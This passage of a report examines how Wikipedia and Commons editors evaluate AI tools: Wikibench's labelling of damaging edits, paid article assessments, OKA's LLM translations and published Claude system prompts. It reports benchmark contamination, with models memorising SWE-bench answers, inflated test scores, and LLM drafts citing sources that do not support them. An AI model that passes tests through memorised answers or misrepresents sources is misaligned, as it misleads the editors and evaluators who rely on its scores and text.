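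The Foundation had also published its plans in a 2019 design task on Wikimedia Phabricator. The plan was for the tool to only suggest labels, let people skip them and make mistakes easy to revert. These are good principles, but they don't specify what a label is for.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Kevin, had uploaded a picture of a Putnam's jumping spider. It depicts that species, but also a spider, an animal, some legs and a leaf, and he said Commons had never agreed on how specific "depicts" statements should be. Commons does have a firm consensus to choose the most precise category. Without a similar rule for "depicts", an editor could not say whether "animal" was a correct suggestion for the picture, and nobody could properly measure the tool's accuracy.

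The closed model didn't learn from contributors' corrections, and contributors couldn't adapt it to narrower jobs. One interviewee wanted it to label the colours in the 30,000 to 40,000 photos of fireworks on Commons, a dull task that he thought it would get right about 95% of the time. He also wanted editors to choose which backlogs the tool worked on. They could have done this even with Google's model.

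The sixth problem is limited support for collaborative evaluation. People on Commons often treat a label as a first attempt. An interviewee called Simon said that if he wasn't sure a garment was a salwar kameez, he would tag it as cloth and hope that someone who knew Indian fashion would correct it. Another interviewee had used a photo of cliff diving in an article about parabolas, a use few taggers would have foreseen. Computer-Aided Tagging was designed for one person to make the final decision. That person had no way to explain the choice, compare it with alternatives or ask for a second opinion before publishing. Others could change the label later, but they wouldn't know the reasons for it, and some disputes turned into edit wars.

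### How Wikibench works

Wikibench gives editors a place to have these arguments. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built it to test how well AI models detect damaging and bad-faith Wikipedia edits. They first interviewed eight Wikipedians about Wiki Labels, the labelling system used for ORES. Wiki Labels was on a separate website, so patrollers who had already judged edits on Wikipedia had to judge edits again there. It normally gave each edit to one person, and labellers could see only their own work.

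With Wikibench, a patroller labels an edit on the page where she is already reviewing it. In a small panel, she records whether the edit is damaging and whether the person who made it meant well. She can mark either answer as low confidence and add a note.

Her answers become her individual label, which only she can change. If she is the first to label the edit, her answers also become its primary label, which is meant to represent the consensus. If someone has already labelled the edit and she disagrees with the primary label, a message encourages her to discuss it.

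Each edit has its own page, which lists everyone's labels and notes and has a talk page attached. Any participant can change the primary label, and Wikibench then notifies the earlier labellers. Wikibench doesn't count votes, because Wikipedia's rules treat polling as a poor substitute for discussion. For example, if three editors labelled an edit as damaging and a fourth persuaded them that it wasn't, the primary label would change. The individual labels would still show the original disagreement unless the three editors revised them.

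The last part is a public page that lists the whole dataset and lets editors sort it by number of labels or by disagreement. Wikibench measures disagreement by converting each answer to a number and calculating the standard deviation, or spread, of these numbers. A confident "damaging" is 1, a confident "not damaging" is −1, and low-confidence answers are 0.5 and −0.5. Two confident editors who disagree therefore produce twice as high a score as two unsure ones, and their edit appears higher on the list. Wikibench records a slight disagreement even if both editors answer "damaging" but only one is confident.

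Together, the two kinds of information separate cases that a single label would hide. When editors disagree and few of them are confident, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if they are all confident, they probably have different standards. In one such case, an edit had split a link in two. Some participants called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read and noted that the guideline wasn't strictly mandatory.

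### Twelve editors, one week

Kuo and colleagues tested Wikibench on English Wikipedia with 12 editors, most of whom patrolled daily. They asked each editor to label at least ten edits and join at least three discussions a day for five days. All 12 exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, and half contributed more than 150, for a total of well over 1,200. The resulting dataset has 757 edits. At least two people labeled 79% of the edits added while all 12 editors were active, but only 57% of the full dataset, which includes edits added after participants began to leave. Only one person labeled each of the remaining 43%, so the primary labels for those edits, like labels from Wiki Labels, don't represent a consensus.

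The researchers also checked whether discussion had produced better labels. They took 90 edits from Wiki Labels and had the 12 participants label them again in Wikibench. They expected people to argue about two-thirds of these edits. Wikibench's primary labels matched the old ones on 57 edits and differed on 33. Five other editors then judged the 33 on an ordinary wiki page, without seeing either set of labels, and their consensus agreed with Wikibench more often than with Wiki Labels.

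That is decent evidence that one person's label is a poor substitute for a community's view. But it comes from a few difficult edits, and the five judges had all volunteered for or shown interest in the same study. They also reached their answers by discussion, as Wikibench users do, so the test may partly have measured how similar the two methods are.

Early in the week, the participants disagreed about an edit that added links to a section already full of them. One argued that too many links make a section hard to read, and another that this doesn't really damage the article. The researchers' definition of damage, whether an edit "causes damage to the article or not", didn't help, so the participants rewrote it without being asked. Under the new definition, labellers compare the article before and after the edit and ignore anything else the editor could have improved. An edit that makes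 the article neither better nor worse is not damaging. The new definition doesn't entirely settle the dispute about links, but it rules out some bad arguments.

The participants also removed the labelled edits that administrators had hidden from public view, so that everyone could inspect the whole dataset. They added a statement warning that the dataset is not a representative sample. Of the primary labels, 61% are "damaging", far more than in everyday editing, so the dataset would make a tool's precision look too high.

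One participant worried that less experienced editors might follow the "big guys" if they could see who had chosen each label. Wikibench could hide other editors' labels until an editor submits her own, which would reduce the problem for first answers but not in the discussion that follows.

Commons contributors never agreed on what "depicts" means, and a discussion like this would probably be harder to organise there. Yu and McDonald point out that most contributors work independently and few regard Commons as their main project. They suggest starting with groups that share a subject, such as biological species.

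### What the dataset showed about two models

Kuo and colleagues used the finished dataset to compare ORES with a Revert Risk model. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79. The Foundation's own team had found the opposite ranking when it used reverts as the right answers.

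In one example, an editor removed some vandalism, and the vandal repeatedly put it back. Revert Risk correctly classified the removal as likely to be reverted, but a patroller who relied on the score would have suspected the editor instead of the vandal.

Halfaker, who led the team that built ORES, is one of the researchers, and the result supports his complaint that reverts are a poor sign of damage. It doesn't settle the matter, because the labelling wasn't blind. Participants labelled edits on Wikipedia's normal comparison pages, which show who made each edit, whereas Wiki Labels hid this. They may also have found some of the edits through filters that use ORES's scores. ORES may have trained on some of the 90 edits from Wiki Labels, which would have given it an advantage on those edits wherever the old and new labels agree.

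### WikiAnnotate

Wikibench covers single edits, which patrollers can often judge in seconds. Judging a whole article takes longer. The Foundation's existing model for rating articles, which also began as part of ORES, avoids most of that work by counting features such as the amount of text and the number of citations, headings and images.

This worked well enough when only people wrote articles, because anyone who added 30 footnotes had usually done some reading. An LLM can produce the headings and footnotes in seconds. Two articles about the bridge that opened in 1932 might each have 900 words, 12 footnotes and two images. The sources might support the text in one article, while half the footnotes in the other lead to real newspaper stories that don't mention the bridge. The model would give both articles about the same rating.

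In *WikiAnnotate*, Sage Ross asks experienced editors to help build a better tool for measuring how AI use affects article quality. Ross develops software at Wiki Education, which helps university classes write for Wikipedia, and is working with researchers at Princeton and the University of Mississippi. Participants, who need at least 1,000 edits, assess articles on many separate aspects of quality, including problems typical of AI text, such as citations to sources that the AI never opened. The team wants to use these assessments to build the tool, which will probably have an LLM check articles against Wikipedia's standards one at a time.

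Wiki Education already uses Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Ross considers it very good at telling human prose from raw LLM output in samples of a few hundred words, but many students produce a mix of the two, such as their own writing with grammar fixed by AI or an AI draft that they then rewrite. Students who get a warning tend to feel accused of cheating, and they don't find out what is wrong with the text.

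Wiki Education reports that the share of student work that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after staff began giving guidance and sending warnings. It has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, so some of the fall could come from students hiding their AI use better. A tool that measured article quality directly would avoid this uncertainty.

### What the assessments cost

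WikiAnnotate pays $21 for a batch of five articles, or $4.20 per article. Ross expects a batch to take 30 to 60 minutes, which works out at $21 to $42 an hour.

Having three editors assess each of 500 articles would take 1,500 assessments, or 300 batches, and cost $6,300. The table also shows the cost for one or five editors per article.

| Editors per article | Assessments | Payments | Editors' time |
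|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $2,100 | 50–100 hours |
| 3 | 1,500 | $6,300 | 150–300 hours |
| 5 | 2,500 | $10,500 | 250–500 hours |

With only one editor assessing each article, the team could not tell whether a low rating reflected a bad article or a harsh editor. A second editor would reveal disagreements, and a third could break ties. The payments don't cover building the website, recruiting editors or checking for careless work, and staff time for these tasks would probably cost more than the assessments.

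A research grant of $6,300 is small, but few wikis have anyone who could apply for one. Requiring 1,000 edits also limits who can take part. English Wikipedia has many editors who qualify, but a small edition might not have enough for three to assess every article.

Editors get six to 12 minutes per article. In that time they can judge the writing and structure, and perhaps open two or three sources, but they can't check 30 footnotes. Ross notes that LLMs are very bad at representing sources accurately and that people find these errors hard to notice. The assessments may therefore be least reliable on the problem that worries Wiki Education most. Paying by the batch also gives editors a reason to skip the sources, because they earn more per hour if they do.

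Kuo and colleagues offered each Wikibench participant $150. If all 12 had accepted, the 757 edits would have cost about $2.40 each. The five editors who judged the 33 disputed edits could receive $90 each, a total of nearly $14 per edit. That price reflects a week of discussion and an interface that wasn't built for the task. Some people in both groups declined the money because they considered the work part of their volunteering.

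### When models have seen the answers

The main objection to publishing a test set is that developers may train models on it. A model that has memorised the answers will score well on the test but may do much worse on new material.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, which for a while was the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. Each gives a model a description of a real fault, and automatic tests check whether the model's repair works. The original programmers' repairs are also public. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models had been trained on at least some of the tasks or repairs.

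OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task. In one case, Gemini received only a task's ID and returned the corrected code with the right line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

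Wikipedia test sets are at least as exposed. Wikibench stores its labels on ordinary Wikipedia pages, and the researchers also published them on GitHub. Companies that build LLMs train on text from both sites. Even without the labels, the training data may include a later version of an article that shows what happened to an old edit.

The Foundation can leave test edits out of the training data for its own classifiers, but not for an LLM that an outside company trained.

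Tool makers can also inflate a score without training on the answers. Suppose a volunteer writes 20 versions of a prompt, each of which would be right 80% of the time in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 examples. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would be about 87%. In practice, the versions would fail on many of the same examples, so the best score would be closer to 80%. But a volunteer who honestly reported it would still be overstating how well the tool does on new examples.

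Secrecy would make it harder to find mistakes in the test itself. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. At least 16% of the whole set was therefore faulty, even though three software engineers had reviewed every task before release. One test rejected correct code from models because it lacked a function with a particular name, which the task description didn't mention.

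The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had the same kind of problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of its 731 public tasks. A mostly automated review found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its researchers could do this audit because they had the tasks and the reference answers, and Wikipedia editors need the same access to dispute a label.

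Automatic tests can also pass work that the people responsible for a project would reject. The research organisation METR (2026) paid maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written repairs, and they would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. Similarly, an article with the right number of headings and footnotes can score well on the existing quality model and still annoy editors.

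### Fresh examples, hidden examples and dated versions

Test makers can limit these problems in several ways, and each has a price.

Editors can keep adding fresh examples. Wikipedia constantly produces new ones, and Wikibench's panel collects labels while patrollers do their usual work. The test set stays mostly open, because editors can publish each batch as soon as they have used it for testing. However, this takes continual labour, and scores from different batches are hard to compare. A tool whose score rises from 80% to 84% may have been tested on an easier batch. Editors can check this by running the old version on the new examples, unless the company behind its model has retired that model.

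The makers can also hide part of the set. If a team kept back 100 of its 500 assessed articles, volunteers could adjust their prompts on the other 400 and run a final check on the hidden ones. The hidden assessments would have cost $1,260, and most editors could never read them. A score of 80% on only 100 articles would have a margin of error of about eight points. Every test of a commercial model would send the hidden articles to the company that runs it, so they wouldn't stay entirely secret.

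Editors may not accept a test set with hidden labels. The Wikibench participants threw out edits that only administrators could see, and one of them told the researchers that people need an extra level of trust in data they use to evaluate such influential tools. A wiki could let a few trusted editors check the hidden labels and publish the whole set when a new one replaces it, but other editors couldn't verify the score until then.

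OpenAI recommends two milder precautions for public sets: putting them behind a password, and adding a "canary", a unique string of characters that AI companies can search for when they remove test data from their training material. A password keeps out most automated collectors, and editors can still get access by asking for it. But the data would have to move off Wikipedia's public pages, away from the talk pages where editors discuss it. A canary lets the data stay fully public, but it works only if companies look for it and everyone who copies the data also copies the string.

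Dated versions let readers see which test produced a score, though they don't prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research group publishes its own results for that benchmark, is a good example. In February 2026 the group upgraded the software through which models attempt the tasks, and scores rose significantly. It called the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested important models and left older results out of its main graph. Over the next month it made three smaller changes, giving each a version number and noting whether it expected scores to change. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the page. Keeping these records takes care, and retesting takes computing time, but neither makes the benchmark less open.

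Wikipedia's software saves every version of a page, so Wikibench already has most of this record. The record matters more for Wikibench than for most test sets, because any participant can change a primary label at any time. A tool's maker could change the labels on edits that the tool got wrong, perhaps sincerely believing the tool was right. Other editors could find the changes in the page history, but someone who saw only the new score would not know about them.

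AI companies compete on programming tests but have little reason to train a model to do well on 757 Wikipedia edits. If they contaminate a wiki's test set, it will probably be by accident. Volunteers who adjust a prompt against the same public examples every week are more likely to inflate the scores. Before a wiki votes on adopting a tool, editors could label 100 new edits that the tool's maker has never seen, then publish them with the result. At Wikibench's rate this would cost about $240, or nothing if patrollers did it as part of their normal work.

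## Paid AI translation: how public instructions were audited

In January 2026, English Wikipedia editors had to judge an AI workflow that had already produced thousands of articles. They had no test set like Wikibench's, only the articles and the project's public instructions.

The workflow belongs to the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and uses LLMs "to automate most of the work". Its home page promises public processes and transparent work. Jonathan Zimmermann, who edits Wikipedia as 7804j, announced the project in October 2022. In January 2026 he reported that over 80 editors had produced more than 13,000 articles, including 4,800 in English. *Ten thousand translated articles*, which he published that April, gives the lower total in its title and reports that roughly half the articles were in Spanish and Portuguese.

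### How OKA's translators work

Under OKA's instructions, a translator picks an article from the tracker, a public spreadsheet that ranks articles by priority, and checks that English Wikipedia doesn't already cover the subject. She copies the article's code, including footnotes, and pastes it into a chatbot below a prompt. Most of the prompt is about formatting, such as leaving book numbers alone and replacing links with their English equivalents. She pastes the result into a draft page, proofreads it, and checks the links and citations. If a passage has no source, she finds one or deletes the passage.

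English Wikipedia doesn't let paid editors publish new articles directly, so a volunteer has to accept the draft, which can take three months. The translator declares on her user page that OKA pays her, and labels the article as OKA's work on its talk page.

The stipend starts at $397 a month and rises to as much as $452 for regular translators, and to between $525 and $634 for those who mentor others. Ilyas Lebleu, who later proposed English Wikipedia's March 2026 policy on AI text, calculated that $397 a month for 40-hour weeks is $2.29 an hour. According to a job advert quoted in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, translators are expected to produce 5 to 20 articles a week. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA has no fixed quota and pays by the hour to encourage careful work.

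OKA's own figures suggest that the advertised workload is heavy. In a study of its translators, 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. At that pace, a full-time translator would finish four or five articles a week. A translator producing 20 a week would have two hours for each, including time to check sources.

### The dispute over pay

The pay became an issue during a discussion on the noticeboard where editors bring problems to Wikipedia's administrators. Kagi (2026), a page from the search company Kagi, preserves more than a month of the discussion. Zimmermann wrote in it that the stipends were above the minimum wage in the countries where the translators lived. Qcne, the editor who had started the discussion, called this "disgustingly exploitative". Zimmermann replied that OKA awards grants rather than hiring employees, and that it supports people in regions with a lower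 cost of living.

Another editor, Toadspike, compared the $397 with World Bank figures for average monthly income, which were $139 in Nigeria, $159 in India and $427 in Colombia. Toadspike concluded that these figures seemed to contradict the accusation, but didn't know where OKA's translators lived. The Colombian figure, the least favourable to OKA, may be the most relevant, because Zimmermann's article gives the example of a translator in Latin America.

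ClaudineChionh objected more to the arrangement than to the amount. The translators were contractors with little protection, and their income depended on the goodwill of a community that OKA had not consulted. Zimmermann confirmed that he hadn't asked English Wikipedia's editors before starting, and said he hadn't realised they expected him to.

### What the instructions revealed

Qcne opened the discussion on 19 January with a long report that quoted OKA's public documents. In one tab of the tracker, "Simplify lead", OKA told translators to paste the opening section of an existing article into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep any changes that made it easier to read. An editor who came across one rewritten opening could not have known that it was part of a campaign without seeing the tracker. Qcne argued that OKA should get agreement on Wikipedia before running such campaigns.

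The instructions also named the models, and had recommended Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a starting point for translations. Some editors objected because Grok had recently been in the news for generating sexual images of real people. Others worried about bias in the text. Zimmermann answered that he had picked Grok because it did best in an earlier, less detailed comparison, and that its known problems were very unlikely to appear in a translation about French history.

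Another passage advised translators to open a new account with a different email address if they reached a chatbot's usage limit. When an editor raised this, Zimmermann replied "...yes, and?"

The instructions on accuracy were fairly sensible and might have reassured someone who read nothing else. They warned that LLMs sometimes invent content and that a translator who failed to catch it could lose her Wikipedia account. The "Simplify lead" tab told translators not to change any content unless they had checked that Gemini's output was correct.

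Publication led to one quick improvement. On 26 January Piotr Konieczny, an editor who defended OKA throughout the discussion, suggested that the translation prompt should tell the model not to add or leave out anything. Zimmermann changed it the same day and invited other editors to revise the instructions themselves. The prompt now includes "Do not add text that wasn't in the original article".

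The other half of the new sentence, which instructs the model to "not omit any paragraph of references", seems to contain a typo and should probably read "paragraph or references". Taken literally, it covers the list of references but not the paragraphs of the article. A copy of the page from April 2026 still had this wording.

### What only the translations revealed

Lebleu, a native French speaker, took the first five articles translated from French in a category that lists OKA's work and compared them with the originals.

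| Article | What Lebleu found |
|---|---|
| 16 May 1877 crisis | One offline source replaced by another without explanation; otherwise very good |
| 20,000 Colombian peso note | Very accurate |
| 1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster | A few changed words; otherwise very good |
| 1879 French Senate election | Half the text not in the French article, with citations to irrelevant pages |
| 1914 French mobilization | Unsourced paragraphs carried over and expanded; one new claim contradicted later in the article |

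In the Senate article, a claim about the voting system cited two pages of a dictionary of ministers. Those pages covered four men who had died long before the election. Lebleu had earlier found a similar fault in a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family. The page cited for the family's origins listed other families, alphabetically from Cadelac to Cado.

Nobody could have learned any of this from OKA's instructions, and the articles don't fully explain it either. Konieczny concluded that the translator of the Senate article had failed to check for the model's inventions. Zimmermann wrote that in the most serious case, which he didn't name, a translator had added content, and that the AI draft had made this bad decision easier to miss. If he is right, a better prompt would not have prevented that case. The chatbot's original output would show which additions came from the model and which from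 the translator. OKA tells translators to paste that output into a Google document, so it may still exist for some articles.

Lebleu concluded that the average OKA translation was "certainly good" but that its text and sources didn't always match. Five articles are too few to give an error rate, since one serious failure in five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%. Finding one does make a very low rate less likely, because if only 1% of the articles had such a fault, a random sample of five would include one about 5% of the time.

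Checking more articles would take a lot of skilled time. Another editor, Iseult, had spent an hour trying to verify four sources in one article. OKA's public dashboard shows that the project has added 738,000 references across all languages. At Iseult's pace, checking them would take one person about 90 years of full-time work, though many would be easier than those four.

The volunteers who accept drafts don't normally compare every sentence with its source. Toadspike, who had reviewed some of OKA's drafts, pointed out that nobody expects them to, and recalled a case in which several reviewers had missed serious faults.

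Checkers also need to know both languages. Gnomingstuff, who doesn't speak Polish, used Google Translate to check an article about a street in Warsaw. The check found real errors, including a house described as built, rather than designed, by its architects. But Gnomingstuff also looked at the wrong house number and questioned the phrase "glazed staircase", which another editor later defended as correct English. The translator joined the discussion, explained her choices and accepted several of the corrections.

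### OKA's comparison of models

In late 2025 OKA studied its own work with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation. The study covered the 119 articles mentioned above, in ten language pairs, and recorded what translators corrected in the AI drafts before publication. They changed 27% of the AI's text. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

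These figures seem inconsistent with OKA's instructions, which state that LLMs correctly translate more than 90% of a text. If corrections of both kinds were about the same length, translators changed roughly 20% of the text because of faults in the AI's output. Many of those changes may have concerned style or formatting, which could explain the difference.

The study's main limitation is that it counts only the errors translators noticed. If a translator missed an invented citation and left it in place, the study did not count it. The results show how much work the drafts needed, but not how many errors reached readers. Gnomingstuff thought the study mostly looked for faults like spelling errors, while volunteers who clean up AI text were finding much deeper ones.

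Zimmermann linked to the results on 20 January, the day after Qcne's report, and announced that OKA now recommended Claude and ChatGPT instead of Grok. The study had begun before the discussion, so the editors' complaints may not have caused the switch. The instructions still described Grok as easier to direct, with a higher daily limit. They also noted that Gemini tended to summarise or omit content and that DeepSeek had trouble with Wikipedia's code.

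Zimmermann's article reports "substantial variation between models" but gives no scores for any of them. It doesn't include the prompts or the corrected drafts, and it doesn't mention whether OKA has published them. Readers can't tell from the article how far ahead Claude and ChatGPT were, or use it to repeat the comparison with newer models.

### The four-warnings rule

Qcne wanted to bar OKA's translators from editing articles directly, and several others agreed. On 23 January asilvering proposed something milder, with four parts:

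- Translators must check everything they add against the cited source.
- A translator who receives four correct warnings within six months, for content that its sources don't support, will be blocked if anyone finds another example.
- Editors may delete a blocked translator's work without checking each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.
- The rules apply only to content written after their adoption.

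404 Media reports that editors adopted restrictions on translators who make repeated errors but didn't ban OKA's translations as such. It quotes the second and third parts of the restrictions. The third part probably matters most to volunteers, who could otherwise spend weeks checking text that a translator had produced in days.

Some editors thought the rule punished the wrong people. Gnomingstuff argued that it was hard to blame translators for using AI when OKA had told them to, and ClaudineChionh gave only the "weakest possible support" because the workers would suffer for poor management. Toadspike doubted that anyone would check more articles than before. As written, OKA's own rule was also stricter, since two formal warnings from OKA usually ended a translator's grant.

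The first part caused the most argument. Konieczny thought that translators should look for text the AI had added or left out, but should not have to verify what another Wikipedia had already accepted. Asilvering replied that OKA's translators had lost the benefit of the doubt. Zimmermann supported most of the proposal but predicted that checking every offline source would make translation "effectively impossible".

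### What OKA changed

By April, Zimmermann was describing a rule very close to the one he had resisted. Translators could no longer translate a sentence unless they had checked by hand that its cited sources supported it, and they couldn't expand on the original. Applied literally, the checking requirement would exclude a lot of material that cites printed books.

The April copy of OKA's instructions contains different advice. In its citations section, translators are told to "briefly check" sources that aren't behind a paywall, and the guidelines still include suggestions to expand articles or combine material from several languages. OKA may have given translators the stricter rule elsewhere, or may not have updated these passages yet. Either way, an editor who relied on these passages would misunderstand what OKA now requires.

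OKA also introduced a second LLM to compare the completed draft with the original article. The translator gives it both texts and a prompt asking for discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA was rolling this out as a requirement and that it seemed "highly effective" in early use. In his April article, he wrote that OKA was still testing the prompts. The translation section of the instructions doesn't list a prompt for this comparison, so editors can't suggest changes to it there, as Konieczny did with the first model's prompt.

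This check should work well on faults like the one in the Senate article, where half the text had no counterpart in French. It could also detect a swapped footnote. It won't detect a false claim translated faithfully from the original, because the second model compares the two articles without opening their sources. Detecting that would take a source checker like Alaexis's, which can't read most printed books. Zimmermann agreed that using AI to check AI can fail badly, and called the step an addition to human review.

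OKA was also considering having translators review each other's work before publication. Zimmermann offered in January to draft a process and try it with a few editors, and in April he was still studying the idea.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for translations made since these changes. OKA's labels would make one fairly easy to produce. Bilingual editors could pick 100 articles at random from before the changes and 100 from after, and check five citations in each. At Iseult's pace, this would take 250 hours. Samples of this size would be large enough to detect a fall in the share of articles with serious faults from 20% to 5%, but not from 1% to 0.5%.

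### Whether openness counted against OKA

Zimmermann's main defence was that editors had flagged well under 1% of OKA's articles for serious problems, and that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions or suspensions. But the share flagged depends on how many articles editors check, and nobody had checked most of them. In the discussion that Kagi preserves, Zimmermann had acknowledged that people would find more examples if they looked. His stronger argument was that the errors had to be weighed against thousands of useful articles, and Lebleu's generally favourable verdict on the other translations gives it some support.

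Another editor, Athanelar, argued that OKA selects its translators, pays them and tells them how to work, so it should expect some to cut corners and plan for that. Zimmermann compared OKA to a university that awards scholarships and isn't liable for everything its students publish. Athanelar answered that if a scholarship student proved unqualified, people would ask how carefully the university vets its applicants. Athanelar's argument seems stronger, and Zimmermann himself agreed that extra safeguards were useful for an organised project of this size. Editors had also come to trust him less because he used an LLM to help write his replies and at first wouldn't say so.

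Zimmermann told 404 Media that he would prefer the same standards for everyone, though he recognised that people often hold organised, funded projects to higher ones. The March 2026 policy still allows LLM translation under a separate guideline, so a volunteer could copy OKA's prompt from its public page and make the same mistakes. Editors could warn or block her as usual, but the special rule on deletion would not apply to her work. If she didn't mention the LLM, they might never connect her errors with it.

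OKA's openness also made the case against it much easier to build. Qcne could quote the tracker, and Lebleu could find the five articles because OKA's translators had labelled them.

The scrutiny also had causes other than openness. Editors had been complaining about duplicate articles and poor English since OKA's first months, because they had read the translations. Wikimedia's rules require paid editors to disclose their payment, so OKA could not legitimately have hidden the payments. A project that adds thousands of articles would have attracted attention even if its prompt had been secret.

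The labels also helped OKA. Lebleu could use them to find good translations as well as the bad one, and Konieczny could point out that the five articles had different translators, only one of whom had produced the worst failure. Editors had this evidence when they settled on a rule for repeat offenders instead of the ban Qcne wanted.

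## Published system prompts for Claude and Grok

When OKA's translators paste a public prompt into a chatbot, the model has already received a system prompt from the company that runs it. Of the eight AI companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots, Claude and Grok.

People who use Claude or Grok can read these prompts but can't change them, whereas Wikipedia administrators can at least adjust Tone Check's settings. Outsiders mainly gain information, some of which has turned out to be misleading.

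### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024, starting with those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the release because prompts can serve as documentation that companies never thought to write. The prompts include instructions not to open replies with "Certainly!" and to act as if Claude could not recognise faces (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*).

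Anthropic promised to publish later changes too. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, Alex Albert, who handled Anthropic's developer relations, said these changes would not cover the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

At first Anthropic published Claude's system prompts on a single page and marked changes between versions in bold. By September 2026 each model had its own page with dated entries. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026.

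Outsiders have made the archive easier to use. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (April 2026) describes turning the archive into a version history with Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. He gave each change the date of the prompt it came from, so readers can see which words Anthropic added or removed between any two models.

He had a better version built in September, after Anthropic rearranged its pages. This version checks for new prompts once a day and uses an OpenAI model to summarise the differences. He didn't want to use Claude for this because Claude's system prompt might influence the summary.

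### One deleted line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, lists what was different. Anthropic had greatly expanded the rules on child safety and added instructions to attempt a task before asking the user about minor details. It had also deleted this line:

> Claude avoids saying "genuinely", "honestly", or "straightforward".

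Readers can tell from the old prompt that Anthropic wanted Claude to stop using these words, presumably because it used them too much. The prompt doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 used them, whether the instruction worked, or why Anthropic removed it.

Willison reasonably presumed that the new model no longer had the habit, but by September the line was back in the prompt for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added that the words "come off as disingenuous". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the line a "hot fix", a quick patch for a habit either hard to train out of the model or reported too late.

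A developer could measure the line's effect through the API, which lets her write her own system prompt. She could send Opus 4.7 the same 200 questions with and without the line and count how often the three words appear in the answers, though she still wouldn't know why Anthropic deleted it.

Lines that supply recent facts are much easier to interpret. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which was trained on more recent data. Willison (2026) quotes a similar notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which states that US export controls made Anthropic suspend access to two models in June 2026 and that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". If Opus 5 describes the suspension correctly with web search turned off, the notice is almost certainly the reason.

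Most changes fall somewhere between these two cases. The table gives three from the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

| Change | An outsider's explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules against reproducing song lyrics | Willison suspects a link to a lawsuit by two music publishers | News of the lawsuit broke within days of the change |
| No more rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude | Breunig suggests that conversations had ended too abruptly or that people had used Claude less | None; he would love to see the data |
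| General advice about searching instead of suggested numbers of searches | Breunig suggests that the model had followed the numbers too literally | Anthropic also advises developers to simplify their instructions for newer models |

The second change matters most to users but is the least explained in the published text. Anthropic could have made this deletion to improve conversations or to keep people in them longer, and readers can't tell which from the deletion alone.

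### What Anthropic leaves out

The search rules in the table don't appear in Fable 5's published prompt. Breunig worked from an unofficial copy in a GitHub collection of leaked prompts. Its sentence about "genuinely" matches Anthropic's official text word for word, but this is only weak evidence that the search rules are authentic, because whoever made the copy could have taken that sentence from Anthropic's site.

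Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page of the archive, explains the gap. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". It doesn't publish the versions used in other chats, including all those with web search on. The caveat seems to be recent, since a copy of the page with older wording lacks it. The unpublished versions are probably the ones that matter to anyone who uses Claude to check facts.

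Claude also receives a description of each tool it can use, such as web search or a map. Anthropic doesn't publish these either. When Willison asked Claude in April for an exact copy of the descriptions, it listed 23 tools, including ones for sports results and recipes. He considers the descriptions arguably more important than the prompt for people who want to get the most out of Claude. They might affect whether Claude opens a newspaper story or relies on the excerpt in the search results.

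The gaps can also make a comparison misleading. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. Fable 5.1's doesn't mention ending conversations, so a careful reader might conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn the feature. Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about it in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The model described a longer procedure, with several attempts to redirect the conversation before a warning, and attributed it to an extra block of instructions outside the core prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer fits what Anthropic now admits on its index page.

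The prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) refers to messages that the company has not published. It lists six reminders and warnings, such as "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", that Anthropic may send Claude during a conversation. It explains what one of them is for but doesn't give the wording of any.

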